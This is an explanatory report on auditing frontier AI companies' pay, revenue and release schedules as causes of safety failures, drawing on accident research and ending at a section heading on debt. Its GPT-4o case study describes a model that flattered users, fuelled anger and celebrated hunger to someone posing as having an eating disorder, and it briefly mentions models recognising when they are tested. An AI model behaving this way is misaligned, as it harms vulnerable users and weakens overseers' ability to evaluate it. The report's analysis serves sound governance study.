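# Auditing an AI company's incentives as a way of assuring safety

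## What an incentive audit is and why it is proposed

An incentive audit is an independent examination of a company's revenue, pay, release schedule and governance as causes of safety failures. So far, outside assessors of artificial intelligence have mostly tested the AI model itself to find out what it can do. Suppose a company plans to release a new model in March. A tester can set the model to attack a copy of a bank's software and record how often the attack works. An incentive auditor asks the company who loses money if the release is delayed until April. It might be a sales director whose bonus depends on first-quarter revenue, or the company as a whole, if a large customer's contract carries a penalty for late delivery. The auditor thus learns what the people in charge would lose by acting on a bad test result.

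The auditor examines the company's revenue, pay, release schedule and governance. On revenue, the auditor asks who pays the company, for what, and how badly it needs the next payment. Pay covers salaries, bonuses and shares, and the events that trigger them. The release schedule shows how much time safety work gets and what happens when that work runs over. Governance covers who may approve, delay or stop a release, and who can overrule or dismiss that person.

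The proposal mainly concerns frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. These companies have had unusual freedom to decide how much outside scrutiny to accept. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, Kahn (2026) quotes Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, on how such companies handle outside safety checks: "They kind of write their own rules."

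### Terms

Assurance is evidence and argument that give someone outside a company justified confidence in a claim about safety. A company's engineers may have excellent grounds for trusting their product, but a hospital or an insurer has no assurance until it can see those grounds or rely on someone who has.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, then gives assurance that stated information is accurate, that the organisation meets a standard, or both. The part about meeting a standard is difficult to apply to an incentive audit. A financial auditor can check a company's accounts against written accounting rules, but no comparable rules specify which bonus plans are safe for an AI company. The incentive auditor has to argue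 from evidence about what causes failures, so the conclusion's strength depends on that evidence.

A model evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Brundage and colleagues also use "evaluation" for assessments of organisations, so this report uses the narrower term "model evaluation" to distinguish the two methods.

An incident is an event in which an AI system, or another hazardous product or plant, contributed to real harm. A model deceiving its testers in a laboratory is not an incident, nor is a company skipping a test if no harm follows. How much harm is enough is a matter of judgement. Brundage and colleagues compared their list of risks with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of reported cases. Their list did not cover entries without very significant harm, such as a machine-learning book with invented citations. With a lower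 threshold, more events would count as incidents, and the same companies might rank differently.

An indicator is a measurable feature of a company meant to reflect the strength of an incentive or a safeguard. Examples include the share of a product manager's bonus that depends on the launch date and the days between the end of safety testing and the release. Companies may game indicators by improving the measured number without improving the safety it stands for. For instance, a company could write a safety target into every bonus plan but set it so low that everybody meets it.

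### Policy, practice and rewards

An incentive audit checks whether a company's rewards work against its safety policy. For example, the policy might forbid any release until the safety team has signed off on tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. An outsider could also check whether that policy exists or whether staff follow it, but those checks are not incentive audits.

The outsider can check that the policy exists by reading it. Outside graders of AI companies have mostly worked from published documents of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 75% on the criterion that it "has a strong risk culture". The stated reason was that the company's framework mentions embedding risk-aware practices in daily work, and the supporting quotations come from the framework itself. Graders who see only public documents have little else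 to go on, but a sentence about risk-aware practices is weak evidence of how engineers behave in the week before a launch.

An auditor checks that staff follow the policy by asking for the sign-off, comparing its date with the release date and interviewing the people who ran the tests. Most current proposals for auditing AI companies include checks of this kind. Brundage and colleagues give a sample finding that a company kept to its own release gate, the condition a model must meet before release, in a particular deployment. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an account of US developments by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, describes auditors who would verify safety protocols and legal compliance.

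The incentive auditor starts from the same sign-off and asks what would have happened to the person who refused to give it. The head of the safety team may report to an executive whose bonus depends on the launch, or the last person to hold up a release may now work in another department. In such a company, the form may be complete and correctly dated every time while the tests behind it shrink from one release to the next. Brundage and colleagues describe this danger, in which companies press their safety staff to test less, or to approve a model too early, so that it ships on schedule. The two kinds of audit overlap somewhat, because a compliance auditor who interviews staff will also hear about deadlines. But a compliance auditor is trying to establish what the company did on a given occasion, while an incentive auditor is trying to establish what its people have reason to do next time.

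### Why examine the company at all

Testing an AI system reduces risk only if the company acts on the results. In May 2026 more than a hundred researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Their report gives the example of a company that discovers worrying behaviour in its own system. The company may escalate the problem quickly and work to reduce the risk, or it may play the problem down and get on with other priorities. The group thinks the resulting risk depends in large part on the company's processes for identifying and responding to such problems.

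The same group judged that established methods could probably have prevented some recent AI incidents, and it called for research into the internal processes that lead companies to omit safeguards or apply them only partly. If the judgement is right, inventing better safeguards would have helped little in those cases, because the companies already had access to usable ones. It is still unclear why they did not use them, and a model evaluation cannot reveal the reason.

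The Singapore group also observed that some AI companies have recently revised their safety frameworks when a risk threshold had been crossed or when new regulation took effect. An auditor who only compares conduct with policy would pass a company that had rewritten its policy shortly before the audit. The revision may have been sensible, but to judge that, the auditor needs to know what the company stood to lose by keeping the old threshold.

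The underlying problem is a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues point out that frontier developers pursue capability, speed and market position while also deciding when their own systems are too risky to release. They give this as a reason for outside audits in general, but it is an even more direct reason to examine the conflict itself, especially now that some models can recognise when they are being tested.

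An incentive audit is useful only if it reports more than the well-known fact that AI companies want to make money. It might find, for example, that the person who signs the safety form at one company loses a bonus by refusing to sign, while the pay of the person who signs it at a competitor does not depend on the launch at all. Outsiders cannot normally see such details, and a company could change them.

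### Three claims that need separate evidence

The case for incentive audits depends on three claims: that incentives cause safety failures, that an auditor can measure those incentives, and that the measurements predict incidents. Each could be true while another is false, and evidence for one gives little support to the others, but people often treat them as a single claim.

Financial incentives can also push a company towards safety, which makes the causal claim less obvious. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents an economic model of an AI provider and the firms that build products on its system. Those firms bear costs when the system proves unsafe, so they value a safer one, and the provider can charge them higher access fees for it. The provider therefore invests in safety out of self-interest, and competition among the customer firms generally raises that investment.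 The paper also finds that audits and fines would increase safety investment further, but would reduce profits from adopting the technology and might slow adoption.

This result is theoretical, and the mechanism works through costs that reach the provider's customers. Harm to a stranger who has no dealings with any of these firms affects their decisions only if a court, a regulator or bad publicity turns it into a cost for them. Even so, an auditor who finds strong commercial pressure cannot treat it as a hazard without further inquiry. A company that sells to cautious hospitals and one that sells to consumers impatient for new features may be under equally strong pressure in opposite directions.

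Measuring incentives raises different problems. Two auditors who examine the same company using the same evidence should reach roughly the same conclusion. Their indicator also has to capture the incentive itself, not just the company's description of it. The 75% score for risk culture shows how a precise-looking figure can rest on the wording of a document. Some incentives are also much better recorded than others. A bonus plan is a written contract that an auditor with access can read, but if everyone in a company knows that the chief executive dislikes delay, the pressure may be powerful and appear in no file.

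Forecasting requires the strongest evidence, because researchers must establish an audit score's predictive validity, meaning how well it forecasts later incidents. For this they need dated scores, enough companies to compare, and enough later incidents to count, but there are few frontier AI companies and their history is short. An indicator could also measure a real cause accurately and still fail to predict which companies will have incidents, if all of them face the same pressure and so receive similar scores. Finding deadline pressure behind an accident supports a causal explanation, but it does not show that anyone could have identified that company beforehand, because companies without accidents had deadlines too.

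The claim that matters most depends on who uses the audit. An insurer can set a premium from any indicator that predicts incidents, even if it doesn't cause them. Brundage told Kahn that insurers may come to demand audits before they insure AI companies. A regulator who wants to ban launch bonuses needs the causal claim, because the ban achieves nothing if the bonuses are only a sign that the company is rushing. A board that wants to fix its own pay plan needs the claims about causation and measurement, but not the one about prediction.

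### How common the practice is

*Auditing of AI* (2024) traces audits of an organisation's safety to the Industrial Revolution in nineteenth-century Britain, where workplace safety audits became one way to hold employers to account. Today, safety auditors also work in aviation and food production. They use checklists and interviews to judge whether an organisation manages safety adequately, mainly to assess and improve its safety culture. They belong to, or hold certificates from, bodies such as the British Safety Council or the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration.

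The Singapore group reported in July 2026 that audits of organisational safety are not common in the AI industry. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no established precedents for assessing AI companies' risk culture or internal processes, and of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture. Neither group singled out pay or revenue. But incentive audits are narrower and more intrusive than the organisational audits that both groups describe as rare or missing, so it is fair to conclude that no established profession audits AI companies' incentives as such. Brundage and colleagues also list material a company might open to auditors. The list, which they call non-exhaustive, includes board minutes, approval emails and interviews with senior executives, but no pay plans or revenue records.

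In September 2026, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Chiodo's advice bears directly on auditing incentives. He says that auditors need access to people above all, and that an auditor with a million documents gets no further than one with none. Krywko also reported that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit of any kind. Brundage has founded an institute, AVERI, to develop auditing standards, though it does not intend to conduct audits itself. Auditors are also hard to recruit. Kahn notes that few people have both the technical and governance skills needed, and that the companies they would audit often lure them away with lucrative offers.

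Demand for auditors is nevertheless about to rise. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes a September 2026 accord in which six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised independent audits and stronger internal controls. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six have now agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Also by 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are to follow by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, which is a governance measure, but none of the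 dated commitments mentions revenue, pay or the pace of releases.

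## How incentives turn into safety failures

A reward causes harm indirectly. It leads someone to make a different choice, which uses up part of a safety margin, meaning the spare time, capacity or checking that lets an organisation survive an error. Later, an ordinary fault or mistake occurs that the reduced margin cannot contain.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) compares past disasters with the way companies develop AI, and its account of the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident contains each of these steps. Factories near the plant needed electricity to meet their end-of-quarter production quotas, so staff at the plant put off a planned safety test for many hours to keep power output high. The delay created a hazardous condition that the late shift did not recognise.

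The chain from incentive to safety failure can break at any point. A safety engineer may ignore a launch bonus, or a company may have tested so thoroughly that losing a week of testing does no damage. An auditor who finds the bonus has found a possible cause, but still has to trace what people did because of it and which protection they weakened. Researchers disagree mostly about whether people knowingly trade safety for reward or do so without anybody deciding to.

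### Dividing effort between speed and safety

The economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom built the standard model of how workers respond to rewards. Their 1991 paper, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considers jobs in which some parts are easier to measure than others. One example is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and instead drill the skills on the exam. Another example is a factory worker on piece rates, who may produce more goods at lower quality or neglect the machines.

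A simple version of the model has two tasks. A worker puts effort e₁ into speed and e₂ into safety, and gains b₁ and b₂ for each unit of effort. The safety reward b₂ can include anything that makes the work worth doing, such as pay, professional pride or fear of blame. The effort costs the worker

½(e₁² + e₂² + 2γe₁e₂)

The squared terms make each further unit of effort more tiring than the last. The number γ (gamma), which lies between −1 and 1, describes how far the tasks get in each other's way. A positive γ means that effort on speed makes safety work more costly, as when both have to fit into the same afternoon. The worker adds effort to each task until the next unit costs as much as it earns, so b₁ = e₁ + γe₂ and b₂ = e₂ + γe₁. Solving the two equations gives

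e₁ = (b₁ − γb₂)/(1 − γ²)

e₂ = (b₂ − γb₁)/(1 − γ²)

In the formula, a larger reward for speed, b₁, lowers safety effort whenever γ is positive. The table uses γ = 0.5.

| Reward for speed (b₁) | Reward for safety (b₂) | Effort on speed (e₁) | Effort on safety (e₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.13 |

Between the first row and the second, the company raises the reward for speed but not the reward for safety, and safety effort falls from 0.13 to zero. The worker is so busy with speed that the first unit of safety work would cost 0.5, exactly what it earns, so the worker gains nothing by starting. Total effort rises from 0.87 to 1.00, and a manager who watches only delivery dates would think the new bonus had worked. In the third row, the company has to raise the safety reward to 0.6 to get back the safety effort it had in the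 first.

The result depends on γ. If the tasks do not interfere (γ = 0), safety effort stays at 0.5 whatever the company pays for speed. If work on one task makes the other easier, a bonus for speed increases safety work. Automated tests could have this effect in software, because they catch dangerous faults and also save engineers time. An auditor therefore can't infer neglect from a large launch bonus alone. The auditor also has to find out whether the people who receive it do the safety work, and whether the two jobs compete for their time.

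Holmstrom and Milgrom were chiefly interested in cases where an employer cannot measure one of the tasks. A company can easily verify a launch date but not the care that went into a test, so it may be unable to raise b₂ through pay. It can still reduce b₁. In their example of a building contractor, the work is worthless without the hard-to-measure part, so the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for finishing on time. They assume that people will willingly do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks. Their other remedies are to restrict competing activities and to split the job, so that one person does the measurable tasks for strong rewards and another does the rest for weaker ones.

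The paper's evidence comes from ordinary commerce. Electronics firms, for instance, were more likely to employ their own sales staff where it was hard to measure what each person sold. Under the model, these employees should earn lower commissions. Such findings suggest that employers adjust contracts to what they can measure, but don't show workers endangering anyone. The model also assumes that the employer values both tasks. A company that bears little of the cost of an accident might set b₁ high and accept the loss of safety effort.

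### Drift towards the boundary

The sociologist Diane Vaughan doubts that people in organisations often weigh gains against losses. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), she criticises what she calls the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers break rules whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. She cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public-sector bodies that found careful weighing in only two. An economist could answer that the multitask model applies even if people never consciously calculate, as long as their effort follows reward. But the difference matters to an auditor, because people who do not know what they are giving up cannot report it in an interview.

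Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, explained in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) how safety can erode without anyone choosing it. He pictured daily work as movement within a space with three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of acceptable performance, beyond which an accident may happen. People try small variations in their work to cope with the day's problems, which Rasmussen compared to the jostling of molecules in a gas. Managers press for efficiency, which moves work away from economic failure, and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures push work towards the limit of acceptable performance.

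Hazardous systems usually have several layers of protection. When one lapses, the others still prevent harm, so there is no small accident to warn people that the system has moved closer to the boundary of safe operation. Rasmussen concluded that these layers are likely to decay over time under constant cost pressure.

Rasmussen's diagram of the 1987 Zeebrugge ferry disaster traces the capsizing to decisions by many separate parties. The ship was less stable because a shipyard had added equipment, truck companies routinely exceeded their loads, and there were too many passengers aboard. Operations managers created time pressure and transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the crew had to change the docking procedure. Each party could see what it would save or find convenient, but not how much of the safety margin others had already used. Rasmussen thought that if somebody had prevented the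 final error in such a case, a different one would very likely have caused the accident later.

For this reason, some obvious remedies work less well than expected. If a company widens the safety margin, people tend to adapt and use up the extra room. Safety campaigns counteract cost pressure only while they last. Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary visible, so that people know when they are close to it. That is hard for an AI company, which can count the days it spent testing a model but may not know how many it needed.

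### How deviations become normal

Vaughan found a similar drift in NASA's records. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings failed in a booster rocket. A presidential commission described managers who, under schedule pressure, broke internal rules and went ahead over engineers' objections. Vaughan at first accepted this account and chose the case as an example of misconduct. In the thirteenth month of her research, she examined three of the most controversial alleged violations and found that all of them complied with NASA's rules (Vaughan, 2004, *Theorizing disaster*). The commission had understood a "waiver" of a launch constraint as a decision to ignore it, but at NASA a waiver was a signed document recording that staff had carried out an extra review and approved an exception.

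She called this process "the normalisation of deviance". People come to see departures from an expected standard as normal and acceptable because each one passes a proper review and no disaster follows. Engineers had originally predicted no damage to the booster joints. When a shuttle returned with an eroded O-ring, they treated it as a warning, analysed it and judged the risk acceptable. After the next flight succeeded, that judgement became a precedent, and over the years they accepted more and more erosion. Managers and engineers, including the engineers who later opposed the final launch, mostly made these decisions together.

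Vaughan attributes the drift to three conditions. The team working on the boosters had come to believe that the damage was tolerable. NASA and the engineering profession both regarded compromises between cost, schedule and safety as normal. The third condition, which she calls structural secrecy, was that the organisation's structure obscured the problem even though nobody was hiding it. Before a launch, engineers at the lowest level of review argued for a day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the review had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes and no longer included the contradictory data.

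Money influenced these decisions, though not through a bonus. One manager told Vaughan about spending far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on their O-rings. Boosters with failed parachutes sank and were expensive to lose, whereas O-ring erosion "didn't have serious economic consequences". This is one person's recollection six years after the accident, but it matches the shift of effort in the multitask model. The more expensive problem got more attention, which could happen without the manager ever deciding that the seals mattered less.

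The threat of punishment has little effect in such an organisation. Vaughan argues that penalties deter people only if they believe they are doing something wrong, and NASA's staff believed they were following procedure.

### Two applications to AI companies

Barkett, Graham and colleagues argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (September 2026) that the conditions for this kind of drift already exist at frontier AI companies. They name four mechanisms. Production pressure shifts the burden of proof to those who want to delay a release, who must show that it is dangerous. Past success creates false assurance, because each model deployed without catastrophe becomes a reason to accept the next. Structural secrecy keeps safety researchers' concerns from the people who decide on releases. Independent oversight weakens where companies define, run and enforce their own tests,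 which Barkett and colleagues compare to Boeing's role in certifying the 737 MAX.

Their evidence from inside AI companies is thin. They rely largely on public statements by departing safety researchers, revisions to safety policies, and the gap between how models perform on tests and how they behave in use. They admit that this evidence would also fit companies learning under difficult conditions, and write that "consistency is not proof". They also acknowledge that several AI companies employ large safety teams and publicise the risks of their own products, which NASA and Boeing did not do at a comparable stage, and that this difference might favour the AI companies.

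Barkett and colleagues propose studying successive versions of companies' safety policies to distinguish learning from the normalisation of deviance. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information, whereas if it is normalising deviance, they should follow competitive events, such as a rival's release, and the wording should become more permissive. Outsiders could start now, since the policies are public. The two explanations will be hard to distinguish when a rival's release also provides new information about what models can do. The Singapore group observed that some companies revised their frameworks after crossing a risk threshold, which could fit either explanation.

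In *Unsafe at any AUC* (July 2026), Kroll and colleagues list six lessons that they think the AI industry has failed to learn from earlier disasters, including lessons about misaligned incentives, permanent rush and a culture in which nobody wants bad news. They describe AI companies as having goals and reporting lines that reward releases and growth, and safety reviewers who have no veto. They expect people who work in information technology to recognise these conditions. Their comparison with past disasters is a reasoned analogy, and it does not establish how many AI companies fit the description or how serious the problems are.

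Silicon Valley Bank is an example of how incentives can corrupt the tools meant to warn of danger. When a stress test by the bank's risk department showed that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates, the department changed core assumptions in the risk model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and its depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

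### What disasters alone cannot show

Almost all of this evidence comes from organisations that failed. Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them exhaustively, and they say the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Rasmussen also drew on court reports from disasters, including those at Bhopal and Chernobyl.

Suppose that 90 out of 100 companies work under severe deadline pressure, and that nine of those 90 have a serious accident, as does one of the other ten. The accident rate is 10% in both groups, so pressure made no difference. But investigators who study only the ten companies that had accidents will find severe deadline pressure at nine of them, and could mistake it for a cause. Even thorough accident reports can't correct this mistake, because they leave out the companies that had no accident.

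The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents, summarised in the encyclopaedia article *Accidents, Normal*, includes the same complaint. Investigators who find two conditions at a plant after an accident blame those conditions without visiting the plants that had both and no accident. Hundreds of chemical plants could have caused a catastrophe like the one that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, but only the Bhopal plant did. The US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same potential. Differences in other conditions, such as the wind direction or whether an unwarned population lived nearby, kept them from becoming catastrophes.

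Hindsight also changes how people describe a workplace. In the 1980s, US safety inspectors declared a chemical plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before it had an accident. They returned afterwards, called the plant an accident waiting to happen and fined the owner.

Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found evidence of normalised deviance in every industry it covered, from rail to healthcare. The review collected studies that had applied the concept, so this breadth is weaker evidence than it seems. Vaughan's work is stronger in one respect. She reconstructed almost a decade of decisions, including those before successful flights, so she could trace how the standard changed before anyone knew the outcome. But her material comes from one programme at one agency. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* calls her 1996 book prescient in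 light of the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, but a repeat at the same agency is only weak evidence that her work can predict which other organisations will fail.

### Accidents that incentives do not explain

Perrow's own theory is a more basic challenge to incentive audits. He argues that some accidents come from the structure of a technology, whatever its owners want. Two features make a system vulnerable. Interactive complexity means its parts can affect each other in ways the designers did not foresee. Tight coupling means the system has little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because another teacher can take over a class. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant has both features, and Perrow calls the resulting accidents "normal" because the system makes them inevitable, even if they are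 rare.

His main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Four things failed, including a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. In its purest form, such an accident involves no production pressure and no serious mistake by anyone, so an audit of incentives beforehand would find nothing to report.

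This objection applies to fewer accidents than it seems to. *Accidents, Normal* describes failures of single components as far more common than system accidents, and as preventable. It also doesn't count Challenger, Bhopal and Chernobyl as system accidents, because people made large, avoidable mistakes in each. Production pressure matters even in system accidents, because it multiplies the small failures that can combine to cause them. Incentives can also affect design. American power companies scaled up a compact naval reactor to save money, while Canada's reactors are reportedly safer and less efficient. An audit of the operators' bonuses decades later would miss that decision.

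Analysts disagree about which accidents belong in which category. Barkett and colleagues attribute Three Mile Island to years of informal workarounds, and Kroll and colleagues cite Chernobyl as a disaster in which the components worked as intended. Both readings may be partly right, but they show how easily a well-documented accident can support more than one theory.

High-reliability researchers answer Perrow differently. They studied complex, tightly coupled organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, that could have failed catastrophically many times and rarely did. They credit training, learning from experience and attention to safety at every level. Kroll and colleagues add that such organisations value maintenance, investigate small irregularities and give staff overlapping responsibilities so that they check each other's work. If these researchers are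 right, complexity makes accidents more likely but management can still prevent them, and an auditor can examine whether a company has these practices.

The high-reliability reply has its own selection problem, because the researchers chose organisations for their success, and others with the same habits may have failed. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested high-reliability theory and Perrow's theory against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system, and found high-reliability theory the weaker of the two. He reported that training was ineffective, that people often failed to learn from accidents, and that group interests and production pressure took priority over safety. His version of Perrow's theory therefore includes incentives. But Sagan, like Perrow, started from things that had gone wrong, and his near misses are also cases in which something prevented a worse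 outcome.

Large internet companies have borrowed some high-reliability habits in what they call site reliability engineering. As Kroll and colleagues describe it, managers agree in advance how much failure, such as downtime, a service may have. Once the service exceeds that limit, engineers can delay new features, and a senior manager who overrules them must explain the decision in a written review. This weakens the incentive to ship, because managers settle the limit before anyone has a launch to defend. However, downtime is frequent, easy to count, and tolerable in small amounts, whereas rare, catastrophic failures don't give a company a running total to check against a limit.

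### What an auditor should look for

The multitask model implies that an auditor should look at all the rewards attached to a job, because a safety bonus means little by itself. The auditor also needs to know what the same person earns for speed, whether that amount has recently risen, and how many hours the person has to divide between the two tasks. A company that doubled its launch bonuses and left its safety bonuses alone may have reduced its safety work without changing its safety policy.

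An auditor can detect Rasmussen's drift only by looking over time and across departments. Four days of testing for a single release tells the auditor little, but a fall from twenty days to four over six releases is worth investigating, particularly if the security team cut its own checks over the same period because it was counting on the testers. The auditor should ask each department which protections it assumes the others still provide.

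To detect normalised deviance, the auditor should read approved exceptions closely. Complete paperwork does not rule the problem out, since NASA's was in order. The auditor should compare each exception with the original standard instead of the previous exception, and check whether the company ever tightened a limit after a model exceeded it. The auditor should also compare the engineers' first risk assessment with the summary that reached the person who approved the release.

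If Perrow is right, the auditor also has to ask how quickly a fault could spread and whether staff could withdraw a model in time. Answering those questions requires engineers, and the answers may differ between companies with identical pay plans. The high-reliability research also gives the auditor reason to examine near misses, especially what happened to the people who reported them. Some companies appoint an official critic, but Kroll and colleagues note that in experiments on team discussions, dissent had limited effects when colleagues regarded it as a formality. An auditor could check for this by asking for the last decision that the critic changed.

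These accounts also imply different timescales for repair. In the multitask model, safety effort recovers as soon as the company corrects the rewards. If Vaughan is right, engineers would keep applying the standards they had learned to accept under launch bonuses, even after the company abolished the bonuses.

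## Revenue models and financial pressure

Launch bonuses and cost targets usually reflect the company's needs, so an auditor also has to examine its revenue. The source of the revenue affects which kinds of harm would be profitable. A chatbot company that sells advertising, for example, earns more when people keep chatting, even if the conversations harm them. Financial pressure, meaning how badly the company needs the next payment, affects how much safety work it will give up to get that payment. The two can vary independently, so a company with a worrying source of revenue may have plenty of cash, while one with a harmless product may have a large loan due soon.

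### What each source of revenue rewards

AI companies can earn money from advertising, subscriptions, usage fees and government contracts. Usage fees are charged for each unit of text or work a model processes, and come mostly from businesses that build the model into their own products. The harms in the table are predicted from who pays the company and what they pay for, so an auditor would still have to check whether they occur at a given company.

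| Source | The company earns more when | Harm this could reward | Pressure the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | people spend more time with the product and reveal what they want | flattery, emotional dependence, hidden steering towards advertisers | advertisers avoid products with a bad reputation |
| Subscriptions | people renew | flattery, dependence, reluctance to refuse requests | very heavy use costs computing power and brings in nothing extra |
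| Usage fees | customers process more text or hand over more tasks | weak checks on misuse, models that act with too little supervision | business customers lose money when the model fails |
| Government contracts | officials award and extend contracts | surveillance or military uses that the public cannot inspect | governments can exclude suppliers with poor safety records |

Advertising and subscriptions could both reward flattery, because people return to a product that makes them feel good. But a subscriber who talks to a chatbot all night pays the same monthly fee, so the company loses money on the extra hours, whereas a company funded by advertising earns more from them.

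Usage fees come closest to the economic model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, in which business customers pay more for a safer system. But people who want to write malware also pay for usage, and the provider loses that revenue if it has strict safeguards against misuse.

Most companies have several sources of revenue, and the largest may have little influence on a particular product. For example, a company could earn most of its money from business customers while its chatbot team works to increase the number of daily users. An auditor should therefore ask which metric each product team reports to its managers, as well as where the revenue comes from.

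### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025). Bloomberg reported, and *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retold, an exchange in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT responded with lines celebrating hunger.

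The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Users' approval affected the outcome twice, first during training. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks users' ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

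User approval then influenced the decision to release. OpenAI ran an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version, and it examined their ratings, which answers they preferred and how they used the model. These users seemed to like it. The company's standard tests also looked good, but none measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the favourable results, a decision it later called "the wrong call". As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, managers gave priority to what they could measure.

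The sycophancy in GPT-4o is good evidence that a company can harm its product by trusting users' approval too much, but weak evidence that revenue was the cause. OpenAI's explanation does not mention revenue, subscriptions or growth targets, and thumbs-up ratings do not measure revenue. People who like a chatbot may renew a subscription or use it more, so those who made the decision may have treated approval as a proxy for revenue. But a charity that used the same ratings and did not test for sycophancy could have made the same mistake while trying to be helpful. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to "short-term feedback" and to neglecting how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, which could have happened with or without pressure to raise revenue.

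OpenAI's withdrawal of the update does not settle the matter either. The company gave up a version that its test users had liked, so it did not put approval above everything else. But users were complaining by then, and OpenAI might have lost customers if it had kept the update.

OpenAI says it measures patterns of use in A/B tests but gives no figures for this update. An auditor with access could ask whether the flattering version increased use, who saw that result before the release, and whether any of them had a growth target to meet. OpenAI has also promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. To check this, the auditor could look for a later release in which testers' judgments and user ratings conflicted, and find out which OpenAI followed.

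### Companies that just meet their forecasts

Evidence on financial pressure is better, though it comes from other industries. Much of it concerns worker injuries, which many US employers have to record.

Stock-market analysts forecast listed companies' earnings, and a company's share price may drop if it misses the forecast. eBay's share price fell 22% when its earnings for the last quarter of 2004 missed the analysts' consensus by one cent. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied whether managers' efforts to meet such forecasts make workers less safe. They combined companies' accounts with injury records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. Their sample contained 868 firms and 35,350 establishment-years, each of which is one store, factory or other site observed for one year (MEC&F Expert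 Engineers, *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure*, 2017).

Injury rates were 5–15% higher at firms that met or just beat their forecasts. OHS Insider reports that about one in 24 workers was injured at these firms, compared with one in 27 at others. That is roughly 42 injuries per 1,000 workers instead of 37.

*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reports that at firms that just met earnings forecasts, injuries rose with output per worker, which suggests that people worked faster or longer. Injuries also rose with cuts to discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. The pattern was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries raise a company's compensation costs more, and at firms with many government contracts. Governments often restrict bids from companies with poor safety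 records, so the last result supports the idea that a customer can push a supplier towards safety.

The comparison is evidence against bad management as the cause of both poor earnings and injuries. If it were the cause, the firms that missed their forecasts should have had the most injuries, but they had fewer than the firms that just met them. But a firm that missed its forecast by a cent had presumably been under the same pressure as one that beat it by a cent. The study may therefore have identified only the firms that met their forecasts by pushing their staff, rather than all the firms under pressure to do so. An auditor also can't tell which group a company belongs to until it has announced its results.

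*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at firms with more analyst coverage, especially where internal governance was weak and unions were rare. Managers at these firms were also more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. Analysts may set targets that tempt managers to cut corners, but they may also make the results harder to hide, so more coverage does not necessarily make a company more dangerous.

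### Debt and shortage of cash

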